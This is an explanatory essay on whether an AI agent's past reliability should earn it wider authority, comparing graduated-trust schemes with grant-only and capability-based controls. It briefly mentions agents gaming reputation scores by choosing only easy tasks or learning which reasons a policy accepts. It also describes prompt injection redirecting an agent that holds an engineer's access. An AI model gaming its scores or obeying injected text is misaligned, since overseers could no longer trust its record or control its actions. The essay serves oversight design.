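# Whether an AI agent's past reliability should earn it continued authority to act

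## What authority and a track record mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own actions and carrying them out through other software. Companies use agents to write and test code, file expenses and answer customers. Some agents now run for days or weeks with access to live systems, and nobody can check every step they take. Whoever runs an agent therefore has to decide how much it may do unsupervised, and its past behaviour is the obvious evidence to use. Security researchers and AI companies disagree about how much, if at all, that history should count.

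### How an agent acts

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The model on its own only produces text, and the harness turns that text into action. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its state and produces effects outside itself.

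In a typical pass through the loop, the model writes a request, for instance to run a command. The harness uses its permission settings to decide whether to run the command, refuse it or ask a person. If the command uses another system, such as a code repository or a payment service, that system checks the agent's credentials, meaning the password, key or token that proves it is allowed access. The harness then adds the result to the text the model reads next.

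Permission settings are different from a sandbox, which is a closed-off part of the computer where the agent's commands run. According to Anthropic's documentation, the permission mode in Claude Code decides whether the agent must ask before an action, while the sandbox limits what the action can reach. In Manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The two controls can also be combined. Under one sandbox setting, commands that can run inside the sandbox do so without a prompt, and the rest go through the ordinary permission check. An operator can therefore change how often the agent asks for approval without changing what it can reach, and vice versa.

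### Ability, authority and autonomy

An agent's *authority* is what its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, permits it to do on their behalf. Its *ability* is what it could do if nobody stopped it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, divide ability into competence, which is what the agent can infer or plan, and affordance, which is what its harness lets it attempt. A mediocre model with a deployment tool can deploy software that a brilliant model without one cannot, but whether a model can deploy software does not determine whether it has the authority to do so.

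It helps to describe an agent's authority by the effects it allows. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that permission to use a mail tool doesn't determine which mail the agent sends, or to whom. They propose that principals specify what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend.

*Autonomy* is how far the agent may use its authority without a human approving each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. They treat the level as a design decision that need not follow from capability. The same model can run at any of the five. For this reason, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) keeps one scale for what an agent can technically do and another for the autonomy its organisation allows.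 Capability informs the autonomy allowed but does not determine it.

A *grant* is the explicit act by which a principal gives an agent stated authority. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what a good grant should specify: the resource, the permitted operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the authority on, and any approval it still needs. In practice, agents often work instead with ambient credentials, meaning whatever access the user's login provides, and so can do far more than anyone intended.

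A *track record* is a log of an agent's actions and their outcomes. Someone has to choose what goes into the log and what counts as a bad outcome, so two operators could keep different records of the same agent.

### A coding agent with 500 clean sessions

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its web service. The agent edits files, runs tests and proposes changes. An engineer reads and approves each change before it joins the main code. Another engineer then deploys it to production, the live system that customers use. The agent has completed 500 sessions without a harmful error, and the company is now considering letting it deploy to production on its own.

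Each of the five things just defined can change in this company while the other four stay as they were.

| What changes | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Ability | The company swaps in a stronger model and leaves every setting alone. |
| Authority | A holiday freeze bars all changes to the main code for a week. The grant stands, but the agent may do less under it. |
| Autonomy | The harness stops asking before each test run. The agent may run the same tests as before. |
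| Grant | The old grant expires and the operator issues a new one on identical terms. |
| Track record | Session 501 deletes a colleague's work. |

The last row matters most for the dispute. After session 501, the agent has a worse record but the same authority, which it will keep until a person or a rule takes it away. The software doesn't link authority to performance by default, so people who want that link have to build it. Others want to leave it out because they distrust performance as a guide.

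The operator's plan also makes two changes that are easy to confuse. It widens the agent's authority by letting it deploy, which it couldn't do before, and it widens the agent's autonomy by letting it do so without human approval. The company could make either change without the other. It could let the agent deploy with an engineer confirming each release, or let it merge code unreviewed while engineers keep control of production.

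The record covers a different kind of work. The agent never deployed anything in those 500 sessions, and an engineer reviewed every change, so the log reflects the engineer's judgment as well as the agent's. If the engineer rejected thirty bad changes, a log that counts only harmful errors would not show them. Zhang and Zhang observe that moving from editing and testing to deployment introduces a more consequential effect even when the model, harness and tools are identical. An operator who confirms that the agent hasn't changed could therefore still be relying on a record of different work. Even for identical work, 500 clean sessions put a looser limit on the error rate than most people expect.

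### Two meanings of "earn"

People who say that an agent has earned its authority may mean that its record is evidence of how it will behave. On this view, 500 clean sessions make it more likely that the next one will be clean, and the operator extends the agent's authority for that reason. They may instead mean that the agent deserves to keep its authority because it has done well, and that an operator who takes it away should have to justify it.

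Whether a track record is only evidence of reliability or also gives the agent a claim to keep its authority matters when the agent's expected reliability falls through no fault in its conduct. Suppose a security team discovers that a certain kind of web page can take control of the model the coding agent runs on, though the agent has still made no harmful error. If its record is only evidence, the new finding can outweigh it, and the operator can cut the agent's authority immediately. If the record also created a claim, the operator would have to justify that decision to the agent.

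For human employees the two meanings usually go together, since a good record both predicts good work and, through seniority and employment law, protects the person's position. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that this does not carry over to software. Organisations can give trusted staff wide discretion partly because staff face financial, legal and reputational consequences if they abuse it, and agents do not inherently respond to such incentives. If Shajari is right, one of the main reasons for honouring a claim to continued authority disappears, because the promise of a secure position gives an agent no motive to behave well. People who rely on the agent may still have claims of their own. For example, a customer who has built a business around what the agent may do could reasonably expect notice before that changes.

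Even the strongest advocates of earned authority seem to treat a track record as evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, states in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* that agents should earn autonomy, but adds that their operators can revoke it in seconds and that any significant incident triggers automatic demotion. Shajari rejects the idea of entitlement outright and describes authority as a reversible state that current evidence has to keep justifying. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first meaning, namely what a record allows an operator to predict and how much should depend on that prediction.

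### How users extend trust in practice

Users of coding agents already behave as though a record counts. The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied millions of interactions with the company's models. Part of the study looked at interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with no manual approval of any action. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops).

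Anthropic interprets the two trends together as people changing how they supervise agents, giving them more autonomy while keeping oversight. Beginners approve every action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew over the same months, with the 99.9th percentile of turn length rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Most turns remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

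The study is good evidence that people extend autonomy as they gain experience, but it offers little evidence on whether they were right to, since approvals and interruptions don't measure harm. Testing whether the trust was warranted would require comparing the rate of harmful errors in auto-approved sessions with the rate in supervised sessions on similar tasks. The closest evidence in the study concerns Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is encouraging, but Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and an agent can succeed at a task and still cause damage.

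The rise in auto-approval may also have more ordinary explanations. Claude Code then required manual approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the trend may be users configuring the product to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions have probably had good results with the tool, since those who had poor results had less reason to keep using it. The higher interruption rate may come from harder tasks. The product's models and features changed while users were gaining experience, so their confidence was not based on the record of any single, fixed agent.

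The stakes of past actions matter too. In a separate sample of tool calls from customers' own software, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible. Software work is also unusually easy to test and review. Auto-approving an edit that can be undone in a minute takes much less trust than the coding agent's operator would need to approve a deployment.

Surveys suggest that experience is only one of the things people consider when giving an agent authority, and perhaps not the most important. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners what made them more likely to grant an agent's request. Trust in the tool or its vendor, from experience or reputation, was cited by 57.0%, while 81.3% cited clear limits on the access and 82.2% a controlled or isolated environment. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*,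 asked 203 developers what would persuade them to allow more autonomy. Developers wanted reliability, but in more than half of the answers they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Wu and colleagues also found that autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of work. If developers were matching autonomy to the agent's performance at each kind of work, one would expect more variation between tasks, so temperament seems to play some part.

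Some companies let each user decide when to give an agent more autonomy. The software company Zup gave its internal coding agent an approval mode, in which a person confirms every edit and command, and an autonomous mode. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers moved from the first to the second when they felt ready. At Anthropic, new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode since August 2026 unless the user has chosen otherwise, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company cited its own safety tests and the fact that users approved 97% of prompts, a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people face many requests in a row. New users now start with a level of autonomy that users in the February study reached gradually, and they rely on the vendor's evidence because they have no record of their own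 yet. However, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and deploying to production is the task the operator of the coding agent wants to hand over.

### Three positions

Supporters of *earned authority* hold that an agent's authority should grow with demonstrated performance. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework*, for example, agents move up from "Intern" to "Principal" through a series of promotion gates. Supporters of *grant-only authority* hold that an agent may do only what a valid, current grant covers, however good its record. Wei and Xiong accordingly tie every effect to a grant that the principal issues before the work begins. Supporters of a *fixed ceiling*, including Zhang and Zhang as well as Shajari, let evidence of performance raise and lower an agent's current authority,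 but only within a limit that the principal sets in advance and that no record can raise.

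## The case for authority earned by performance

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) compares two agents in the same system, one that went live yesterday and one that has completed 200 sessions over three months. The second agent has reached its goals, asked for human help at sensible moments and rarely had to undo its own work. The same person issued both agents' credentials, and because a credential doesn't change after it is issued, the software that checks it treats the two agents alike.

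Supporters of earned authority think fixed permissions fail whether an agent does well or badly. There is good reason to give an untried agent narrow permissions, but if it does well, nothing prompts anyone to widen them. If it does badly, it keeps them until somebody happens to check. According to *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, most teams choose between full access, which is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and read-only access, which leaves most of an agent's value unused. AWS adds that an agent can be accurate on Monday and unreliable on Tuesday because someone changed its prompt or model. Shajari points out that authority can become unsuitable even when nobody has changed the agent. A trading agent that passed its evaluation in calm markets may not be fit to trade unsupervised in a crash.

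The view is strong because its remedy seems easy to apply. The operator already has the evidence that distinguishes the two agents, and having more evidence does not, on average, lead someone who weighs it correctly to worse decisions. An operator who ignores the record has to give both agents the same authority, so if the agents differ in reliability, that level will be too high for one or too low for the other. Reviewers' time is also limited, and an engineer who reads the proven agent's two-hundredth routine edit has less time to check the new agent's first.

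In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind build this saving into a general scheme. The more a delegator trusts an agent, the less it needs to monitor and check the agent's work. Agents with little standing work under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention, much as business partners start with small stakes and raise them. The researchers separate reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, the private threshold each delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous task. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, they would grant access only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. They would keep standing permissions based on reputation for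 routine, reversible work.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect reputation to improve behaviour, because an agent with a damaged reputation would lose future earnings. This is hard to reconcile with Shajari's view that agents don't inherently respond to career incentives. The incentive could still influence the company that builds the agent or hires it out, because that company cares about earnings.

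In the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic observes that people usually trust someone's judgment to the degree that they have insight into that person's intentions and abilities, through direct checks, a track record or both. The company says it will give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It does not say how much of that trust should come from a track record and how much from examining the model itself.

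### Promotion through gates

The Cloud Security Alliance published its Agentic Trust Framework as an open specification in February 2026. MassiveScale.AI hosts the full text in its repository and also offers training and certification in the framework. The framework's four levels are named after job grades, so "Principal" here means something like a principal engineer, not the person an agent acts for.

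| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report on it | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Propose actions, and carry out each one after a person approves it | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Act within set limits and notify people afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Act alone within an approved domain, passing unusual cases to people | Top level |

An agent that starts as an Intern therefore needs at least 14 weeks to reach the top. At each step it must pass five gates:

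- **Performance.** Accuracy must exceed 95% for promotion to Senior and 99% for promotion to Principal. The agent must also have been available for more than 99% of the time at the first step and 99.9% at the last.
- **Security validation.** Every step includes a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit. Penetration testing begins with promotion to Senior, and adversarial testing with promotion to Principal.
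- **Business value.** The organisation defines measures of success and records a baseline. From Senior upwards it also calculates the return on its investment.
- **Incident record.** The agent has had no critical incident at its current level. From Senior upwards, staff must also have analysed the causes of any incidents and verified the fixes.
- **Governance sign-off.** The technical and business owners approve every promotion. The security team joins them from Senior upwards, and a risk committee for Principal.

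Under this scheme, an agent needs a good record to be promoted, but an audit or a refused signature can still stop it even if its performance numbers are perfect. Promotion from Intern to Junior widens an agent's authority by allowing it to change things, while promotion from Junior to Senior mostly widens its autonomy.

The coding agent with 500 clean sessions works roughly as a Junior, and letting it deploy to production on its own would make it a Senior. The number of sessions doesn't matter because the framework counts weeks, so an agent that handled five requests in a month has served as long as one that handled five thousand.

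The accuracy figure is the weakest part. The Cloud Security Alliance measures a Junior agent's accuracy by how often people accept its recommendations, but also lists approval fatigue among the main risks at that level. A tired reviewer who accepts everything gives the agent a perfect score. An operator could fix the measure by having a second person check a random sample of the accepted recommendations.

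The Cloud Security Alliance describes an unnamed healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an automated workflow that held too many privileges, so the team started its next agent as an Intern with read-only access. After two weeks the team promoted the agent to Junior, and people then approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The Alliance credits the approach with lower risk and faster work but doesn't report how many incidents occurred before or after. The account ends while people were still approving every action, so it can't show whether the agent's record predicted how it would behave without that approval.

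### Promotion by a running score

AWS replaces the periodic review with a score from 0 to 100, which software recalculates from the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy, which compares the agent's results with the expected ones, makes up 25% of the score. Safety, consistency of behaviour and compliance with guardrails make up 20% each, and efficiency makes up 15%.

The score places the agent in one of four tiers. An agent scoring up to 40 is on probation and can only read and list. From 41 to 70 it can also write, with a human approving high-risk operations. From 71 to 90 it can execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review. Above 90 it has full access, and people audit its work only afterwards. Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests.

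Promotion is deliberately slow. An agent's score has to stay at least five points above the floor of the next tier for the whole 50-action window, so it needs 96 to become fully autonomous. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. Demotion happens immediately when the score falls to the floor of the current tier, when the safety component drops below a separate minimum, or when the system detects an injection, meaning text that someone has planted to take control of the agent.

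The separate minimum for safety matters because, with these weights, an agent that scored zero for safety and full marks for everything else would average 80, which is well inside the third tier.

A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier. The gateway's rules are written in Cedar, a language for access policies in which one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. While the agent is on probation, a prohibition blocks every action that writes, executes or deletes. Promotion removes the prohibition and demotion restores it, without needing the agent's cooperation.

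AWS also collects evidence that a fatigued reviewer can't distort. The system occasionally gives the agent a honeypot, an artificial task with a known correct sequence of actions, and checks whether the agent follows it. Whenever the agent's prompt, configuration or tools change, the new version undergoes adversarial tests, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks its release. Human judgment can still lower the agent's safety score but can't raise it. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposals, its score can't exceed 70.

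The scheme bases an agent's tier on only its last 50 actions. A coding agent can easily take that many in one session, in which case 499 of the 500 clean sessions would have no effect on its tier. Checking the last 50 actions is a sensible way to notice a recent failure but a poor basis for granting full access, since a failure that happens once in a thousand actions will usually be absent from them.

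AWS's other advice is more cautious than its top tier, which grants full access after 50 good actions. Its guidance on approvals recommends limiting any lasting trust to a specific command or resource, and either excluding higher-risk operations or having people reconfirm them at intervals. It advises against ever approving all future operations of a given type. In a post on claims processing, AWS says that most production systems stay at supervised autonomy for a long time. AWS describes the graduated pattern without reporting any results from its use.

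### Fast and slow decline

Slow promotion is commonly combined with instant demotion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that agents load, proposes the same rule for skills. Repeated reliable use under supervision can earn a skill promotion to the top tier, and one safety violation should demote it. The rule is appealing because it looks cautious in both directions. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, found that one version of it fails badly when an agent gets worse gradually.

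The researchers simulated agents whose readiness score combined trust, stability and risk, and mapped that score to six levels of authority. Under the rule they tested, an agent rose a level after three consecutive readings that cleared the next boundary by a margin of 0.05. It fell only if readiness dropped by more than 0.10 between consecutive readings. For comparison, they ran a symmetric rule that required three readings to move in either direction, and a fixed policy that never changed authority. They tested every policy on the same 100 simulated histories, each with a 20-interval period of degraded conditions, and counted how many of those 20 intervals an agent spent with more authority than its readiness supported.

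| Decline spread over | Instant demotion on a sharp drop | Symmetric rule | Fixed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

Instant demotion worked almost perfectly when the decline came all at once. When the same decline took ten intervals or more, the rule never triggered and did slightly worse than a fixed credential, which earned authority is supposed to improve on. The test used synthetic signals and no real agent, so the exact numbers mean little for practice. But the cause of the failure doesn't depend on the simulation, because a rule that reacts only to the speed of a decline will miss a slow one, however large it is.

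AWS's pattern avoids the worst of this because it also demotes an agent whose score falls to the minimum for its tier, although averaging over 50 actions delays the demotion. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining both triggers but haven't tested this. They also report from earlier work that, under their rule, agents in the same current condition could end up as many as three levels apart, depending on the level each had held before. Supporters of earned authority want history to count as evidence about the agent, but this difference came from how the rule carries old levels forward.

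### Recommendations from a signed log

Sato's Progressive Trust proposes that software prepare the case for promoting an agent and that a person make the decision. The proposal is not an adopted standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's entry for version 02 lists Sato as the sole author of an individual draft outside the IETF's publication streams. Version 03, from September 2026, expires in March 2027.

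Before each action, the agent declares what it intends to do and how confident it is. A governing component checks the action against the operator's policy, then permits it, refuses it or sends it to a human. The component signs a record of each step and adds it to a log whose entries can't be changed later. Five scores come from this log alone, so an agent can't raise them by reporting its own success. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5.

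| Score | Question | Evidence from the log | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Does the agent know what it doesn't know? | Declared confidence, compared with whether policy permitted the action | 60 days |
| Judgment | Does it ask for help at the right moments? | What the human decided after the agent asked | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | Does it finish what it starts? | Share of sessions that reached the declared goal | 30 days |
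| Precision | Does it avoid decisions it later reverses? | Share of actions that undo earlier ones | 30 days |
| Adaptability | Does it adjust after a refusal? | Whether a revised attempt succeeded in the same session | 45 days |

The system recommends a promotion when all five scores meet the operator's thresholds and no score is declining. Each score must draw on at least 20 sessions, which is a small sample for detecting rare failures, and 30 days must have passed without a strongly negative event. A human must then approve and sign the promotion, and operators can't turn this requirement off.

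There are three levels of authority, and each promotion raises the agent by one. Sato calls the agent's level a "mandate ceiling", although a good record can raise it. Zhang and Zhang object to using performance evidence in this way.

The rules for reducing authority are less clear. The system recommends a cut when any score falls below a threshold, when a strongly negative event occurs, or when the weighted average of the five scores decays too far. Sato writes in the introduction that operators may automate cuts in response to strongly negative signals, but the detailed rules allow automatic cuts only for the least urgent recommendations and require human approval for the rest. An agent that had drifted slightly could therefore lose authority at once, while one that had seriously broken policy would keep its level until someone answered the alert. AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance instead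 demote agents automatically after the worst events.

In an invented example, a travel-booking agent has an average of 0.79 after 10 sessions, but the system recommends nothing because the record is too short. After 30 sessions the average is 0.87, and the system proposes moving the agent from level 2 to level 3. The human sees that one of the agent's requests for help led to a session being stopped, which turned out to be the right decision, and approves the promotion.

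The figures in this example don't all follow from the rules. Under Sato's default formula, an agent that never reverses an action scores 1 for precision, and one that reverses 5% of its actions scores 0. The booking agent reversed one action in 47, or about 2.1%, which should give it 0.57, but Sato gives it 0.90. An operator who took thresholds from the example but calculated scores with the formula would promote hardly any agents.

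### How a score decays

An agent that did well six months ago and has been idle since may no longer be reliable, so each score drifts back towards 0.5 when no new evidence arrives. The half-life is the time in which the distance from 0.5 shrinks by half. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which applies the same idea to agents that share a memory, gives an explicit formula. With *H* for the half-life in days, it amounts to:

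score after *t* idle days = 0.5 + (last score − 0.5) × 2^(−*t*/*H*)

A score of 0.9 with a baseline of 0.5 and a 30-day half-life falls to 0.7 after 30 idle days and 0.6 after 60, because its distance from the baseline halves every 30 idle days. With the 60-day half-life that Sato gives to self-assessment, the score would still be 0.7 after 60 days.

Decay lowers an agent's score but doesn't directly change its credential. The agent that fell from 0.9 to 0.6 keeps the same credential unless the drop crosses a threshold and leads to a cut. In Sato's example, the booking agent sits idle for 45 days and its average drops to 0.71, but it stays at level 3. If decay has taken any score more than 0.2 below its peak, the system must warn a human who is about to issue a new credential.

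Any new event restarts the decay period, so an agent with a little work each month loses much less of its score than one with none. The score decays only when the agent is idle, so a busy agent keeps its score even if the operator has replaced its model.

Two of Sato's rules contradict each other for scores below the baseline of 0.5. One forbids any score from rising without new evidence, while the other lets a low score rise towards the baseline over time. Under the second rule, an agent that had fallen to 0.2 on a 30-day score would recover to about 0.43 after two months of doing nothing. That makes sense if 0.5 means "we no longer know", but an operator may not want to forget a bad record as quickly as a good one.

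### What the scores reward

The case for earned authority depends on weighing the evidence correctly, which starts with measuring whether the agent's actions were right. The self-assessment score doesn't quite measure this, because it depends on whether the policy permitted an action, and a permitted action can still be wrong. An agent gains most when it declares high confidence and the policy permits the action, and loses most when it declares high confidence and the policy refuses. If the coding agent confidently merges a change that is within its permissions but silently corrupts customer records, its score goes up.

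The score also depends on how strict the policy is. An agent with broad permissions has few requests refused, so it can declare high confidence every time and look well calibrated. An equally good agent under tight rules will look worse. Promotion could therefore raise the score without any improvement in the agent.

The judgment score has a different weakness. An agent gains points when it asks for help and the human stops the action, redirects it or approves it after some thought. It loses a little if the human approves within 30 seconds, a default that operators can change. Sato rightly argues that without some penalty, an agent could collect points by asking about trivial things. But a quick approval can also mean that the request was clear and well prepared, or that a tired reviewer clicked without reading. In the second case the agent loses points because the reviewer was inattentive,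 and an operator who relies on the score will favour agents that ask less. It is harder to defend how the system treats unanswered requests. If an agent asks for help it must have and no human replies before the deadline, the log records a strongly negative event against the agent.

Failing to ask for help lowers the score much less. The score falls slightly if an agent repeatedly declares uncertainty and carries on without asking for urgent help. An agent that is wrong and declares no uncertainty loses no points for judgment, although that is the failure an operator would most want to find.

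Two of the remaining scores have similar problems. An agent loses precision points for reversing its own mistake but keeps them if it leaves the mistake in place. Humans can exempt reversals with outside causes, such as bad weather in the travel example, but not those that correct the agent's mistakes. After a refusal, the system tells the agent which parts of its stated reasoning would have to change to get a different result. The agent gains adaptability points if it revises its reasoning and succeeds, but none if it accepts the refusal and stops. It could therefore score well by learning which reasons the policy accepts.

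None of the five scores directly counts harm to customers or data. A defender of earned authority can fairly answer that better measures exist. The Cloud Security Alliance counts critical incidents, and AWS's honeypots have known right answers. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution*, an agent's score changes only after someone outside the agent judges the outcome. That scheme also marks down small samples and scores each kind of work separately, so the coding agent would start at 0.5 for deployment despite its 500 editing sessions. Sato recommends but doesn't require separate records. Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if the agent chooses its own work, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

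### Whether the scores only inform

Sato replies to criticism of this kind that a score is evidence, not a guarantee. A human may approve a request from an agent with low scores or reject one from an agent with high scores, and no agent gains a level without a signature. This is reasonable, because somebody has to make the decision anyway, and a rough history that the agent can't alter is better than none, as long as the reader knows what each number means. For example, a self-assessment score of 0.82 concerns permissions, and a reader who takes it to mean that the agent is right 82% of the time will be worse off than with no score.

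Sato's summaries do little to prevent that mistake. The sample text for a reviewer includes the line "This agent has a strong behavioral track record across 30 sessions." Sato also describes the scores as a signal that a human can act on in seconds. But a reviewer who approves within 30 seconds will lower the agent's judgment score.

The reply also doesn't cover everything the scores can do. Another part of the draft lets an operator's access rules use the scores. In one example, an agent may read the health details in a customer's booking once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgment score reaches 0.70, provided its record is long enough. The credential must already allow that type of access, so the agent never exceeds what a human granted. But nobody decides, when the scores reach those thresholds, that the agent should start reading health records. Operators can use the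 same mechanism to require fewer pauses for approval as scores rise, which increases autonomy without a fresh decision. An operator who wants the scores only to inform people would have to keep them out of the access rules.

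## The case for authority that rests only on a current grant

Sato objected to fixed credentials because software treats an agent with 200 good sessions exactly like one that went live yesterday. Supporters of grant-only authority think this equal treatment is right, because a good record adds nothing to what a person has permitted. The idea comes from computer security, where it is about fifty years old. Newer supporters have added cryptographic signatures and an argument about consent.

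### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for controlling what people and programs may do on a shared computer. The best known is *least privilege*, the rule that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. That limit depends on the job, not on the worker's reliability. If deploying a release requires access to one server, a proven agent needs the same access as a new one.

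One of their examples shows why an organisation might withhold a privilege from somebody it trusts completely. An airline's reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings but can't print the list of everyone on a flight, because the airline wants any police request for that list to reach the right level of management. Since the restriction isn't there to prevent mistakes, even a clerk who has never made one shouldn't have the list.

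Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object. They distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. A promotion that an agent earned in March and still uses in June is such a remembered result, unless something keeps it up to date.

Another of their principles is that a system should refuse access by default. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks somebody who should have access, and that person complains, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets somebody in and may go unnoticed because people rarely try to reach forbidden things in normal work. Unused access also limits what a clean record can show. If the coding agent could have deleted the customer database in every one of its 500 sessions but never had a reason to try, its log would look the same as if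 it had never had that permission.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not as absolute rules. One of the eight is that protection must be easy to use, and grant-only schemes aren't always.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits the damage a program can do with its permissions. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes how a trusted program can misuse a permission on someone else's behalf without any fault in its original code. He calls the account a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

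Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept statistics in a file in a system directory. To allow this, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

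Hardy argues that the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. The code was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the permission. Even years of flawless operation before that change would have been no evidence of what the compiler would do with wider permission. An operator who gives an agent more authority makes the same kind of change.

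Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which authority to use, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, which both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

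An AI agent that works with an engineer's login is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts for the engineer, but it also reads web pages and bug reports written by strangers, and their text can lead it to misuse the engineer's access. Capabilities help less with an agent than with the compiler, because the compiler's code determined which file it used for which purpose, whereas a language model's use of each capability depends partly on what the attacker wrote. A crafted input can redirect an agent without breaking any access rule, as Bucci points out in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops digital identity standards. Capabilities still limit what an attacker can misuse, since an agent with no capability for the billing file can't overwrite it, even if the attacker's text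 persuades it to try.

### One grant from start to finish

A *capability token* is the digital form of what Saltzer and Schroeder called an unforgeable ticket, which entitles whoever presents it to use the thing it names. Anyone who steals a simple ticket can use it, so designs for AI agents tie the token to a particular agent and person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) does this with three linked tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

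South and colleagues give the example of booking a flight. A user could put a credit card number and a budget in the agent's instructions, but the budget would hold only if the model followed it. They would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit, so that even an agent that had misread the budget or been tricked couldn't exceed it.

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, describes the checks in more detail. Like Sato's proposal, this is an individual Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard. It expires on 15 December 2026, and a hosted version is available from Authproof, the company Nelson lists as an affiliation. Suppose the company with the coding agent used Nelson's protocol to let it deploy one tested release:

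1. The team that runs the agent shows the responsible engineer its instructions to the agent, with a proposed scope, a list of prohibitions and a time window. The engineer agrees to a deployment of the web service between 14:30 and 15:00, with no changes to the customer database.
2. The engineer signs these terms with a private key, which produces a delegation receipt. The scope must list specific operations and resources, and Nelson doesn't allow ordinary prose in it.
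3. The engineer's software sends the receipt to a log whose entries nobody can quietly change. The log adds a timestamp, and the agent can't start until the log has confirmed the entry.
4. The agent requests the deployment and presents the receipt. A checker compares the two, and a single failed check stops the action.

Seven checks form the core of the protocol.

| Check | A request that would fail it |
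|---|---|
| Has anyone revoked the receipt? | The engineer withdrew it at 14:40. |
| Is the signature valid? | Somebody added another server to the scope after the engineer signed. |
| Is the time within the window? | The tests overran and it is now 15:05. |
| Does the scope include the action? | The agent also wants to restart the payment service. |
| Does any prohibition cover it? | The agent tries to alter the customer database. |
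| Is this the program the engineer approved? | Somebody has edited the deployment script. |
| Are the agent's instructions the same? | The team has rewritten them since the engineer signed. |

Up to eight more checks apply in some cases. One compares the current model with the one named in the receipt. If the provider has updated the model, the agent must by default stop until a person approves the new version.

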